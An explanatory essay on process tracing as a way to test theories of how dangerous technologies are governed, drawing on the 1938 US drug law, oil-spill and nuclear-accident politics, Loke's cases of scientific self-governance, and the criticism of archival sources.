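# Historical process tracing as a test of theories about how dangerous technologies are governed

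## What process tracing is and why it suits rare, dangerous technologies

Process tracing is a method for testing or building a causal explanation with evidence from a single case about the steps between cause and outcome. Political scientists use it to study revolutions, civil wars, elections and foreign-policy decisions. It also suits the history of dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), ozone-depleting chemicals and tobacco each forced governments, scientists or firms to decide what to do about a hazard. Researchers can use the documents, testimony and order of events in a particular episode to check general claims about such decisions, for instance that firms act only when the law compels them or that states never give up a powerful weapon.

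An imaginary company stops selling a solvent after doctors link it to liver disease in workers. One way to investigate why is to compare firms. If forty firms, including this one, sold the solvent, half were sued over it, and fifteen of the sued firms withdrew it compared with five of the others, that is decent evidence that lawsuits, or something that tends to accompany them, make withdrawal more likely. It does not settle why this company stopped, since even a sued firm may have had other reasons. The alternative is to read the company's own files. If the board voted to withdraw the solvent in March, the first lawsuit arrived in June, nobody mentioned liability in the minutes or letters before the vote, and a February memo reported that a substitute had become cheaper to make, the lawsuit explanation would look weak for this company. The dates alone would not be enough, because directors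 can fear a lawsuit before one arrives. The files provide no direct evidence about the other thirty-nine firms.

Clarke's *Process Tracing*, a chapter for a 2021 handbook, describes a dispute in which researchers using these two approaches reached very different answers. On the night of the 2000 American presidential election, national media reported at 8 p.m. Eastern time that the polls in Florida had closed. But ten strongly pro-Bush counties in the west of the state keep Central time and had another hour to vote. At 8:48, twelve minutes before polls closed in those counties, the media announced that Al Gore had won Florida. Lott estimated that George W. Bush lost 7,500 to 37,500 votes as a result, using a regression that compares changes in one group of places with changes in another. Brady instead asked what had to happen for Bush to lose a single vote. He estimated that of 379,000 would-be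 voters, at most 4,200 still meant to vote in those last minutes. At most 840 of them heard the announcement, 560 of these favoured Bush, and 56 stayed away because of it.

The figures measure slightly different things. As Clarke notes, Brady dealt only with the 8:48 announcement, and Lott seems to have counted the false 8 o'clock report too. But this cannot fully explain the difference between their estimates. If we extend Brady's window to the full hour, assume that every Bush supporter who heard the false report stayed at home, and keep his other rates, the loss is roughly 2,800 votes, still far below Lott's lowest estimate.

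### Mechanisms, evidence and rivals

Brady could dispute the larger number because he split a causal mechanism into links that anyone can check one at a time. A causal mechanism is the chain of actors and actions through which, according to some theory, a cause produces an outcome. *Process-Tracing Methods* (Beach and Pedersen, 2013) treats it as a series of parts, in each of which an entity does something. For example, a lawyer warns the directors, the directors weigh the cost of a lawsuit, and the board votes. The book begins with the finding that democracies tend not to fight each other. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't explain how democracy has this effect.

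Disproving one link refutes a causal claim only if no other route connects the cause to the outcome. The Florida announcement could affect a voter only if the voter heard it, but political causes seldom have only one route to an outcome. Clarke gives the example of the claim that the rise of Nazism helped to cause the founding of Israel. Even if a historian showed that Israel would have come into being without the Jewish refugees who reached Palestine between 1933 and 1947, the rise of Nazism might still have contributed through the war with Germany, which damaged Britain's economy and left Britain unable to govern Palestine.

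Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, explain the method with an example from earlier work. Fifty dominoes lie flat on a table, and an investigator wants to know whether the first one knocked down the rest, somebody bumped the table, or the wind blew them over. Each explanation implies different intermediate events, so the investigator asks whether anyone heard the dominoes fall in succession and looks at how they lie. Bennett and Checkel like the example but warn that dominoes seem only to pass on the push they receive, whereas real intermediate events can strengthen or weaken the effect. Other causes may also act at the same time, as if the table were shaking while the dominoes fell. They also point out that useful evidence may not be part of the causal chain. The dye that a doctor injects before a heart scan doesn't affect the heart, but it shows the doctor where the damage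 is. What directors tell each other in private about their reasons can be useful in the same way.

All of this is within-case evidence, which comes from inside the period, place or topic that the researcher has marked off as the case. A case is an instance of a class of events, and researchers choose how to define the class. For example, they decide whether a firm that sold its solvent business counts as having "withdrawn" the solvent, and the findings depend on that decision. Methodologists also distinguish data-set observations, which are scores on the same variables for many cases, from causal-process observations, which are pieces of information about context, process or mechanism. Records of whether each of forty firms was sued are data-set observations. The February memo is a causal-process observation, and other firms' files may contain nothing like it.

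The memo means little, however, until the researcher asks what else could explain the withdrawal. A rival explanation is a different account of the same outcome, against which the researcher compares a theory. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, puts this comparison at the centre of the method and sorts evidence into four tests according to how much it supports a theory and weakens its rivals. In a 2019 addendum, he adopts Zaks's amendment that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. The company may have feared lawsuits and also liked the substitute. Beach and Pedersen hold that a step-by-step test can establish that a mechanism was present but can rarely rank it against a competitor, unless the two lead to opposite predictions at every step. Researchers can respond by looking for the points, even if only one or two, where the rivals predict different things.

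### Narrative, analogy and comparison

A good historian would also recount the solvent affair in order, and methodologists disagree about what distinguishes process tracing from such a narrative. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett counted a detailed chronicle as the simplest variety of process tracing, in a passage that *George and Bennett on case study methodology* (2014) quotes. They distinguished it from work that turns the narrative into an explanation in explicit theoretical terms. Beach and Pedersen think that a process-tracing study usually cannot take narrative form, because each part of a mechanism needs its own evidence, and some of that evidence, such as the number of documents that different agencies produced, is not an event.

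The historian Clayton Roberts described something close to process tracing without using the term. He wanted historians to trace events in steps so small that a general truth about human behaviour would cover each one. He also thought these truths were platitudes, and feared that stating them would "hopelessly clog the narrative". Bennett and Checkel favour stating them anyway. That seems right for testing a theory, because readers cannot tell whether a step failed unless the author wrote down what it should have looked like.

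Arguing by analogy, which means expecting the same result from a technology because it resembles an earlier one, is quicker than process tracing. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study early attempts to govern atomic energy with later technologies such as AI in mind. They list resemblances (a complex, fast-moving science, a race between states) and differences (states controlled and funded early nuclear technology, while private firms lead in AI). But nobody can tell which resemblances matter without knowing how the earlier outcome came about. If a researcher found that ministers followed the physicists' advice because they had no other source on the subject, one could then ask whether ministers facing the new technology are in the same position. In the 1970s, George designed a way of comparing foreign-policy cases partly to stop decision-makers from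 relying on a single historical parallel.

The survey of forty firms compares outcomes across cases. Adding dates would not change its character, since Bennett and Checkel insist that even a study of annual figures for many countries rests on correlation. A study of one case can also fail to examine the mechanism. In the congruence method, the researcher checks whether the outcome in a case matches what a theory predicts from the supposed cause. A sued firm that withdraws its product would fit the lawsuit theory even if its directors had never read the writ. Comparison can still be useful. Collier values designs that match and contrast a few cases, but thinks they urgently need within-case analysis as well.

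### How the method developed

The term "process tracing" comes from cognitive psychology in the United States in the late 1960s or early 1970s, where it referred to techniques for following the intermediate steps in a person's thinking to uncover the rules of thumb behind decisions. George, a political scientist at Stanford, adopted the term in 1979 for the use of evidence from inside historical cases. Much of his work concerned the psychology of political leaders, and some readers concluded that the method applies only to individual minds. He and Bennett later rejected this view, arguing that a theory about how one economic change leads to another also implies a sequence that a researcher can check.

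The main dispute followed *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), in which Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that qualitative and quantitative research share one logic of inference, which they took largely from regression. They thought process tracing helps because each decision on the way to an outcome counts as another observation. They doubted that it could yield strong causal conclusions, since several mechanisms may operate at once and it may be unclear how much each contributes. George and Bennett replied in 2005 that this view misunderstands the method, which tests whether the sequence of events inside a case fits the theory. They argued that a single piece of evidence that contradicts the expected sequence can expose a flaw in the theory.

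Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't settle what good process tracing looks like. Bennett and Checkel complained in a 2012 paper that the term had become a buzzword that many scholars invoked and few explained. They wrote the paper as the first chapter of their edited volume, *Process Tracing: From Metaphor to Analytic Tool* (2015), in which they and other contributors set out to show how the method works in practice. Beach and Pedersen's 2013 guide has a similar purpose but stricter rules.

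### Why statistics struggle with dangerous technologies

A researcher who wanted to repeat the forty-firm survey with whole technologies would need many that were dangerous enough to raise the question of control, and there are few. Zaidi and Dafoe give examples of technologies for which people set up or contemplated international regimes in the twentieth century: aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications, the internet and nuclear technology. A list several times as long would still be short for a regression with more than a couple of causes.

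The technologies also differ greatly. Standard regression requires unit homogeneity, the assumption that a cause has the same effect in each case. This is hard to believe for dangerous technologies, since there is little reason to expect public alarm to have the same effect on a secret weapons project as on a telephone network. Clarke argues that process tracing differs from quantitative methods because it doesn't require this assumption across a large population, and that the use of words or numbers has little to do with the difference (Brady's argument is full of numbers). But without the assumption, a researcher who mainly wants to establish the links inside a case can't use regression on them, and Clarke thinks methodologists have only begun to explain what replaces it.

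Another problem is that the cases influence one another. Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started work on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but Britain transferred its expertise to the American project, and the American use of the bomb sped up the Soviet project and restarted the British one. Counting these as five independent observations would overstate the evidence.

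Zaidi and Dafoe study a single case, the failed attempt after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control, best known for the Baruch Plan of 1946. They concede that the period is to some extent a single observation (n=1), because one large shock could have led to a different result. They therefore argue that researchers should rely mainly on informative moments throughout the episode rather than on its outcome, and ask how decision-makers responded to information, formed beliefs and devised strategy. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr raised his fear of an arms race with Churchill in May 1944 and with Roosevelt that August. Researchers can use each meeting to test a theory about the influence of experts, regardless of the outcome in 1946.

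Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the failure was overdetermined, given the two powers' conflicting interests, their very different expectations and a mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. This conflicts somewhat with the worry about a single shock, because one shock would probably not have changed an overdetermined outcome. Their advice holds in either case. If luck decided the outcome, it teaches little about causes, and if several causes would each have been enough, we cannot tell from the failure alone which of them produced it.

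The many decision points in an episode are not independent tests, though, because the same officials take part in one after another and their earlier decisions limit their later ones. King, Keohane and Verba pointed out that dependent observations add some information, but less than independent ones would. It is also impossible to learn from a single episode, however closely it is studied, how common its mechanisms are elsewhere.

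### Testing, building and explaining

Beach and Pedersen divide process tracing into three types by purpose. In theory testing, the researcher starts from a theory, spells out the parts of its mechanism, works out what trace each part should have left in the record if the theory is true (an observable implication), and then looks for those traces. In theory building, nobody yet knows the mechanism, and the researcher infers one from the record in the hope that it will hold in other cases too. The third type, which they consider the most common in practice, explains a single outcome. Someone explaining the First World War, for example, will combine general mechanisms with circumstances peculiar to 1914, even if the resulting explanation fits no other case.

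Testing is the use of process tracing that matters for claims about how dangerous technologies are governed, because a claim such as "firms act only when the law compels them" is already a theory about more than one firm. A successful test supports the view that the mechanism was present and worked as expected in the case studied. It does not establish that the mechanism was the only cause, or that the outcome could not have happened without it.

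Zaidi and Dafoe drew their own lessons from the atomic record, so those lessons are products of theory building. They include the claims that proposals which would normally look naive can become official policy, and that policymaking on a powerful technology involves more muddling through than grand strategy. The evidence that suggested a lesson is a poor test of it, so a researcher who wants to test these claims needs other parts of the record, or another technology.

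## Turning a theory into a test and choosing the cases

Many scholars of regulation hold that governments act on a danger after a visible accident. Carpenter and Sin (2007) call this a commonplace in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, and *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) quotes Carpenter and Sin's complaint that hardly anyone had examined it. The claim is hard to test in this form because almost any law follows some accident if one looks back far enough. A researcher first has to break it into steps that would leave traces in the historical record.

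The American drug law of 1938 is a standard example. In September and October 1937, more than 100 people in 15 states died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a drug that patients had used safely as a tablet. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, it was legal to sell an untested drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June, but a senator had introduced the first version of the bill in June 1933, more than four years before the deaths.

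### From accident to law, link by link

The table breaks the accident theory into five links and shows it alongside a rival explanation, that the law was already coming and the accident changed only its timing.

| Link | Who does what | Trace if the accident drove the law | Trace if the law was already coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A product or plant harms people, and doctors or inspectors find the cause | Reports that name the cause | The same reports |
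| Public attention | Editors cover the harm and readers write to officials | Stories and letters that blame a gap in the law | Stories about the harm, few about the law |
| A proposal ready to hand | Officials or legislators present a draft as the remedy | Speeches and memos that cite the accident, and clauses written after it | A draft whose text hardly changes after the accident |
| Weakened opposition | Firms drop their objections, or their allies in the legislature desert them | Lobbyists' letters that advise retreat because of the accident | Compromises that date from before the accident |
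| Law | The legislature votes | A vote that ends a deadlock, on a text that deals with this kind of accident | A vote for which leaders already had the numbers |

Both explanations allow that the accident brought the vote forward, so a quick vote does little to separate them. An old draft doesn't help much either, since the accident theory also requires a proposal prepared in advance. The useful differences are in the text of the law and in whether it would have passed at all.

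The American evidence supports the rival explanation on the second point. Cavers wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason during the five years to doubt that some new law would pass. The food, drug and cosmetics industries expected one too. They feared that defeating the bill outright would turn consumers against them, so they tried to narrow it until it no longer threatened their business. Cavers had helped to draft the bill in 1933 and admitted that he was a biased judge. But his bias concerned the quality of the final Act, and it isn't obvious why that would lead him to exaggerate how likely a weak law had been.

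The text of the law favours the accident theory. According to Ballentine, Congress wanted to prevent another such tragedy, so it added a section requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The drafters of 1933 had kept to the FDA's existing role of detecting violations after the event, and Cavers thought a more ambitious licensing system would have been politically impracticable. So it seems that some law was coming, as the rival theory holds, but that the accident changed its content as well as its date. However, Ballentine was writing four decades later in the FDA's own magazine, and an agency may like to present its history as a series of lessons learned. A researcher could check her account by comparing the Act with the last draft from before October 1937. If that draft already contained the new-drug section, the accident theory would lose most of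 its advantage.

The attention link is harder to support. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir, but Cavers found that the bill never attracted wide public notice. In the index of the *New York Times* he could find only one front-page story about it in five years, a 1935 report of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. If the deaths helped to pass the law, they probably did so through people who were already following the bill. The head of the FDA publicly used the deaths to argue for a stronger law, and in November 1937 the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture for a full account of them. A researcher could revise the link to run through officials and legislators instead of the general public, but the revised theory would then need a test on another accident.

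### What studies of focusing events found

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden disaster that draws the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over who should pay for spills, while the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups then try either to expand the issue or to contain it. This complicates the fourth link in the table, because an accident can rouse the opposition as well as weaken it.

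The oil spill showed how poorly the existing arrangements worked. Eisner (2014) reports that there were four separate cleanup funds, three of them for particular locations, and that the main federal fund held $4 million. Exxon was spending about $1 million a day. Congress already had a bill waiting, as it did in 1937, and *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) lists a government's earlier investment in blocked reforms among the factors that distinguish significant change from cosmetic change. If that is right, the theory is harder to test, because accidents have most effect where a bill is waiting, and that bill might have passed anyway. The length and character of the delay can help show how likely that was. The oil-spill bill had been deadlocked between the two chambers for fourteen years, so it is hard to believe that it was about to pass, while the drug bill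 had been moving slowly through a series of compromises.

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested the theory statistically. He took 380 environmental measures that the House of Representatives voted on between 1973 and 2002 and picked out fifteen that followed one of five disasters: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, Three Mile Island, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. If disasters changed legislators' minds, the same members should have been more likely to take the environmental side on those fifteen. On average they were 5.4 percentage points less likely. The effect ranged from a rise of 15 points after Love Canal to a fall of 27 after Chernobyl. Kahn also found 129 members who voted both before and after the two nuclear accidents on whether to make the nuclear industry liable for larger damages. Twenty-five of them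 switched from support to opposition, and only five switched the other way.

Kahn argues that environmentalists used the disasters to propose more ambitious bills. The sponsors of the post-disaster bills took the environmental side in about 73 per cent of all their votes, against 57 per cent for other sponsors. In the votes up to 1998, the apparent effect of a disaster was a fall of 3.3 points, which shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.7 once he allowed for the sponsor's record. Disasters may therefore change the law mainly by changing which bills reach a vote. But Kahn took his votes from an environmental group's scorecard, which generally leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because an accident that eliminated the opposition would produce near-unanimous votes, like the 375 to 5 vote by which the House passed its main oil-spill bill.

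In Kahn's figures, *New York Times* coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years, and congressional hearings that mentioned Three Mile Island fell from 52 in the 1979–80 Congress to three in the 1987–88 Congress. Yet Balleisen estimates that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because establishing the causes and then writing and applying the rules takes time. Public attention is therefore unlikely to drive the later years of the process. A researcher tracing it to the end should expect to find others driving it by then, such as agency staff with a statutory deadline or an industry that wants one national rule.

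*Policy Shock* (edited by Balleisen and colleagues, 2017) applies the question to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have led to regulation, and they point out that no crisis preceded the Acid Rain Program of 1990. Balleisen's list of what makes change significant also includes the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, a persuasive story about what went wrong, and repeated crises. He adds proximity, meaning whether people think the same thing could happen to them. A nuclear accident abroad may feel close to people in a country that runs similar reactors, or distant if their engineers can point to a different design. Wiener (2014), another editor of the book, notes that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society,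 because people compare it with what they are used to. If so, the death toll would be a poor measure of how strong a shock was.

With this many conditions, a defender of the accident theory can explain away almost any accident that didn't lead to a law by saying, for example, that the victims were too distant or the story was too confusing. The conditions are useful in a test only if the researcher rates them before checking whether a law followed.

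### A checklist for the design

*Process-Tracing Research Designs* (Ricks and Liu, 2018) offers beginners a seven-step checklist for this kind of preparation. The steps below apply it to the drug law.

1. State the hypotheses, with at least one rival. Here they are that the deaths produced the law and that the law was already coming.
2. Draw up a timeline that begins where the supposed cause first appears and ends at the outcome or shortly after. Taken literally, this would start the timeline in September 1937 and leave out everything on which the rival relies. It should go back to early 1933, when officials began to draft the bill.
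3. Draw a causal graph, which is a diagram of the moments that could have changed the result. Some are choices and others are outside events, such as a natural disaster. Solid lines join the steps of the mechanism, and dashed lines show events that may lie outside it.
4. Name the alternative at each moment. In the spring of 1938 Congress could have let the bill lapse again or passed a short law on drugs alone. There must be a theoretical reason to think that the alternative was open.
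5. Work out what would have followed from each alternative. If no other outcome was plausible, nobody made a real choice, and tracing that step adds little.
6. Plan where to look, at each moment, for evidence that the main hypothesis explains what the actor did.
7. Do the same for every rival, looking above all for something that the rival cannot do without. If it is missing, the researcher can dismiss that rival.

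The researcher completes the first five steps before visiting an archive. Ricks and Liu stress that the imagined alternatives in steps 4 and 5 are a guide to what to look for, not evidence themselves. For example, if Congress might have passed a short law on drugs alone, someone should have proposed or discussed one, and committee files are the place to check. Such traces are widely spread. The sources that Carpenter and Sin list for their study of the 1938 Act include the papers of the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, and records of congressional committees, the FDA and the American Medical Association.

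For step 6, Ricks and Liu use a theory by the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong about why strong authoritarian parties sometimes accept democracy. According to the theory, a party does so when it expects to keep winning, sees signs that its best years are over, and chooses to seek legitimacy through elections. Cabinet minutes in which ministers discuss which electoral rules would suit the party would strongly support the theory. Information about the personalities in the opposition would be interesting but would hardly affect the argument. Ricks and Liu warn that most of what researchers learn by immersing themselves in a place or an archive is this weaker kind of evidence.

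The order of the last two steps seems risky. A researcher who spends months collecting support for a favoured theory before turning to its rivals may read ambiguous documents in that theory's favour. Writing down what both explanations predict for each moment, as in the table above, and reading each document with both in mind is safer. Ricks and Liu expect researchers to return to the early steps as new evidence arrives. That is reasonable if researchers keep the original predictions, so that readers can see which ones they changed and why.

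### Other theories to test

The same treatment suits four other theories that recur in the history of dangerous technologies.

Security competition is the theory that governments press ahead with a technology, or refuse to limit it, because they fear that another state will gain an advantage. If the theory is true, assessments of the other state's progress should reach decision-makers before they decide, and policy should change when those assessments change. A programme that continues at full speed after its leaders learn that the other state has given up counts against the theory, at least for that stage of the programme.

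Another theory gives the main role to expert communities, groups of specialists who agree on what causes a problem and have access to officials who don't understand it. It predicts that officials will adopt the specialists' particular reasoning, including points their own department used to reject. The obvious rival explanation is that officials had already decided and went looking for experts who agreed with them. The dates of the first meetings and first drafts can often distinguish the two explanations.

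Those who stress industry influence expect firms to block, weaken or shape the rules that govern them. The best-known academic version of this view is capture theory, which holds that regulation comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Carpenter and Sin present the story of tragedy and reform as its alternative. Researchers can look for a company's wording in the final statute, or for amendments that follow private meetings. The passage of a law is not enough to refute the theory, since firms may expect a law and put their effort into its contents, as drug makers did in the 1930s.

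Finally, the threat of regulation may lead scientists or firms to limit their own work before a government does. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. If this explanation is right, the people who adopted the limits should have discussed a particular official threat beforehand, and the limits should cover roughly what the feared rule would have covered. Pressure from customers and insurers could produce similar limits, as could a sincere fear of doing harm.

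More than one of these theories can be true of the same case. An accident may make a threat of regulation believable, and firms may then use their influence to turn the threatened law into a voluntary code. It is therefore better to compare the theories at a single link in the causal chain, such as the meeting at which a trade association dropped its objections.

### Choosing cases

Methodologists call a case typical when both the cause and the outcome are present, as with the *Exxon Valdez* and the law that followed it. Typical cases suit a first test of a mechanism because a researcher looking for the steps from an accident to a law needs a case where the law was passed. A deviant case departs from the theory's prediction. The Acid Rain Program is one, because Congress acted without a crisis. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 may be another, since Balleisen asks whether the response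 to it was limited or cosmetic. Tracing a deviant case can show which link in the mechanism failed, or which other cause produced the outcome.

A most-likely case is one in which the theory should succeed if it succeeds anywhere, so failure there damages the theory. Mass shootings in the United States look like such a case for the accident theory because they are sudden, they get heavy coverage, and their victims and villain are easy to identify. A defender of the theory might reply that gun laws face unusually determined opposition, which makes the case less favourable than it looks. The reply is fair, but it shows that calling a case most-likely requires an argument, which the researcher should make before knowing the result.

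In a least-likely case, the theory is expected to fail, so success is stronger evidence for it. For the accident theory, such a case might be a country with a censored press and no competitive elections. If an accident there still led to a law, the researcher would have to check how it did so. Officials may have acted for reasons unrelated to public attention, in which case the theory predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason.

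In a negative case the outcome was possible but did not occur. A legislature that had a draft bill, a recent accident and a committee willing to hold hearings, but still passed nothing, is a good negative case. A country without nuclear plants cannot help explain why some governments failed to tighten reactor rules after Chernobyl. The causal chain can also break early, when an accident attracts little attention. Kahn mentions a chemical spill at Basel in 1986 that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine and received relatively little coverage. All five disasters in his own study were media sensations, so his results cannot show how often accidents attract attention.

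The most common mistake is to choose cases by their outcome and then draw conclusions about how often a cause has its effect. Suppose a country had 100 serious industrial accidents in a century and passed twelve safety laws, ten of them soon after an accident. Someone who read the histories of the twelve laws would find an accident behind ten and might conclude that accidents are a very powerful cause of laws. If they started from the accidents instead, they would find that a law followed only ten of the 100. Both counts are correct, but only the second shows how often an accident leads to a law. To judge whether accidents make laws more likely, they would also have to compare that rate with how often laws pass when there has been no accident.

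*Policy Shock* avoids this mistake by limiting its claim. Balleisen and colleagues say they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow a crisis, because they wanted to know how such change happens, not whether it usually does. That is a sound use of such cases. Choosing cases by their outcome doesn't weaken the finding that a lobbyist gave way because of an accident in 1989, but it leaves open how many other lobbyists stood firm.

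Choosing cases by fame causes similar problems that are harder to notice. Well-known episodes are convenient to study because participants have written memoirs and archivists have sorted the papers. But they are often well known because they ended in dramatic success or disaster, so choosing them partly means choosing by outcome. They are also likely to have inspired the theory being tested. For example, most people who read about dangerous technologies know of the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research. A theory of scientific restraint may fit Asilomar because whoever proposed it had that conference in mind.

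### Technologies that people gave up

Episodes of restraint are especially easy to miss. A technology that people build leaves factories, accidents, regulators and lawsuits, while a project that a committee declined to fund may leave only a memo. If the decision came early, later observers may assume the technology never worked or nobody wanted it. A list of cases compiled from memory will therefore make it seem that people nearly always go on to build the technology.

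AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and the governance researcher Matthijs Maas have both tried to correct this by collecting technologies that people had some incentive to pursue but held back from. These collections are a good source of cases that researchers would otherwise overlook. But they can't show how common restraint is, because they also select cases by outcome, this time only those in which people held back.

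The researcher also needs to check each entry before using it as a case of restraint. Someone must have been able to build the technology, or at least to make a serious attempt, and must have had a reason to do so. A costed plan or a rival group that carried on would be good evidence. The researcher then has to find out why the work stopped. A firm that gave up a dangerous product because it was losing money did not restrain itself in the relevant sense, even if it later advertised the decision as responsible. A ten-year delay also differs from abandonment, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

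### Loke's search for cases of self-governance

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 study by Loke, shows how much a quick search can achieve. Loke, then a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, wanted to know whether AI companies might limit their own work. He looked for earlier efforts by scientists or firms, with little government involvement, to deal with a risk to third parties. He gathered about 20 leads from the internet, the literature on self-governance and colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each.

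Loke scored every lead 5, 3 or 1 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to outsiders, and whether it concerned a technology. Private leadership and technology counted double in the weighted average, so an effort could rank highly without addressing much harm to outsiders. An effort with top marks for private leadership and technology but the lowest mark for harm would score 4.2 out of 5, the same as one with top marks for harm and technology and a middling mark for private leadership. However, Loke also used his own judgement when he drew up the shortlist. He considered two further criteria, conflicting interests and the complexity of the risk, but dropped them because he couldn't learn enough about them in an hour's research.

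Seven cases stood out, and he set one aside for lack of information. His discussion of the rest covers the physicists who tried to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939–40, the Asilomar biologists, biology journals that considered restricting publication, synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA, and nanotechnology. He considered the physicists and Asilomar the most successful. From these cases he drew five factors that seem to make self-governance more likely:

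- the risk is salient;
- the government looks ready to step in;
- the field is small;
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers support the effort;
- scientists of high standing support it.

The details of the cases make the factors plausible. Four companies controlled 80 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA, and large pharmaceutical customers pressed their suppliers to screen orders. At Asilomar, support from several eminent biologists was apparently enough, even though James Watson and others voted against the recommendations. But Loke also reports that one of the factors, the threat of regulation, seems to have played no part in the physicists' effort.

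Loke lists a salient risk and a small membership among the factors that make self-governance efforts more likely to occur, but every case on his shortlist is an effort that did occur. The cases differ in how well the effort went. To learn what makes people try, he would have needed fields with these features in which nobody tried. He says self-governance is rare because powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses are rare and governments developed many of them. That may be right, but a search that starts from known efforts would also make self-governance look rare if many efforts had gone unrecorded. Loke partly acknowledges this, as he thinks his search for specific efforts probably missed industries where self-governance came about gradually.

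Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of five factors, which can combine in 32 ways if each is either present or absent. Loke judged that the most successful efforts had nearly all the factors to a high degree, so the cases cannot show which factors mattered. Several cases come from biology in the years after the 2001 anthrax attacks and share much of their background. The person who rated the factors also knew how each effort had ended, which could bias them toward remembering the risk as salient where people acted on it.

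One reader of the study suggested turning the ratings into numbers and testing whether they correlate with success. This would not help much, because with six cases a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If five unrelated factors are tested, there is also a roughly 23 per cent chance that at least one will reach it by luck. Another reader thought that the study provided no very strong evidence for its practical suggestions, and that such work is probably useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses to investigate further. A more specific objection is that the study doesn't adequately support Loke's advice to connect distant risks from AI with present concerns such as data privacy. The cases suggest that salience matters, but not that this is the best way to increase it, and the most successful efforts dealt with much more violent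 dangers than breaches of privacy.

Loke is cautious about his results. He describes the ratings as highly subjective, says that he is not a historian, and is wary of reading causes into a chronological story. The study was a quick way to find hypotheses, with the first reviews taking roughly 20 to 40 hours, and he explained his procedure clearly enough for others to criticise it.

To test, for example, the hypothesis that the threat of regulation makes firms limit themselves, a researcher could choose an industry that Loke did not study and begin the timeline before any official had mentioned regulation. The researcher would write down in advance who should have heard of the threat, when they should have heard of it, and what they should have said to each other about it if the hypothesis were true. The design would also include an industry that faced a similar threat but did not limit itself.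 If the firms in the first industry agreed on their limits before they learned of the threat, the hypothesis would fail for that decision, even though the threat and the limits both occurred.

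## Reading the historical record: archives, court documents and testimony

To find out whether a firm knew of a threatened law before it limited its own work, a researcher depends on records that people wrote, kept and later released. All of these people may have had reasons to shape the record. Source criticism means judging a document by who made it, when, for whom and for what purpose.

| Source | What it can show about a decision | What its makers may hide or embellish | When outsiders can usually read it |
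|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and memos made at the time | What people knew and proposed on a given date | Remarks that would embarrass a superior | When someone releases or leaks them |
| Declassified government files | How a question moved between officials and departments | Whoever controls the archive may hold back damaging files | Often about thirty years later |
| Documents from lawsuits | What a firm's staff told one another about a hazard | Staff who expect a lawsuit write less down | Years later, if the case gets far enough |
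| Official inquiries | The order of events, with testimony from those involved | Witnesses avoid blame, and the sponsor sets the questions | Months to a few years later |
| Interviews | Motives and conversations that nobody recorded | The speaker's own importance or foresight | As soon as participants will talk |
| Memoirs | How a participant wanted others to see the decision | Mistakes and positions the author later dropped | Usually after the author leaves office |
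| Historians' books | How many sources fit together | Evidence that doesn't suit the book's argument | Often only after the files open |

### Documents against memory

Trachtenberg (2006), in *The Craft of International History*, ranks secret documents made at the time above every other source. He argues that officials keep records for their own government's use and have little reason to deceive historians who will read them thirty years later. Officials may still want to mislead their colleagues, so this argument isn't enough by itself, but Trachtenberg also compares separate accounts of the same meetings.

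In December 1959 the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany met at Rambouillet, near Paris. All four described the meeting in their memoirs, and their accounts differ greatly, but the British and French minutes agree closely. Eisenhower recalled rejecting de Gaulle's proposal that the United States, Britain and France act as a kind of triumvirate. But in both sets of minutes, Eisenhower suggests secret arrangements for the three governments to consult one another.

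The American government kept no official record of that meeting. It received a copy of the British notes and later published part of them, so a researcher who found Eisenhower's remark in both a British archive and an American collection would still have only one account of it. Bennett and Checkel warn that documents, press reports and interviews may all originate with a few people who want others to believe a particular explanation. If that explanation is wrong, consulting more of these sources only makes a researcher more confident in it.

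Minutes that summarize a meeting are good evidence that someone raised an argument, but not of who raised it first. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an official named Bromley Smith took minutes of President Kennedy's meetings without knowing that Kennedy was taping them. Trachtenberg found that almost every sentence in the minutes matches at least one passage on the tapes. But because Smith wanted to give the gist, he made the discussions sound more focused than they were and didn't always keep remarks in order.

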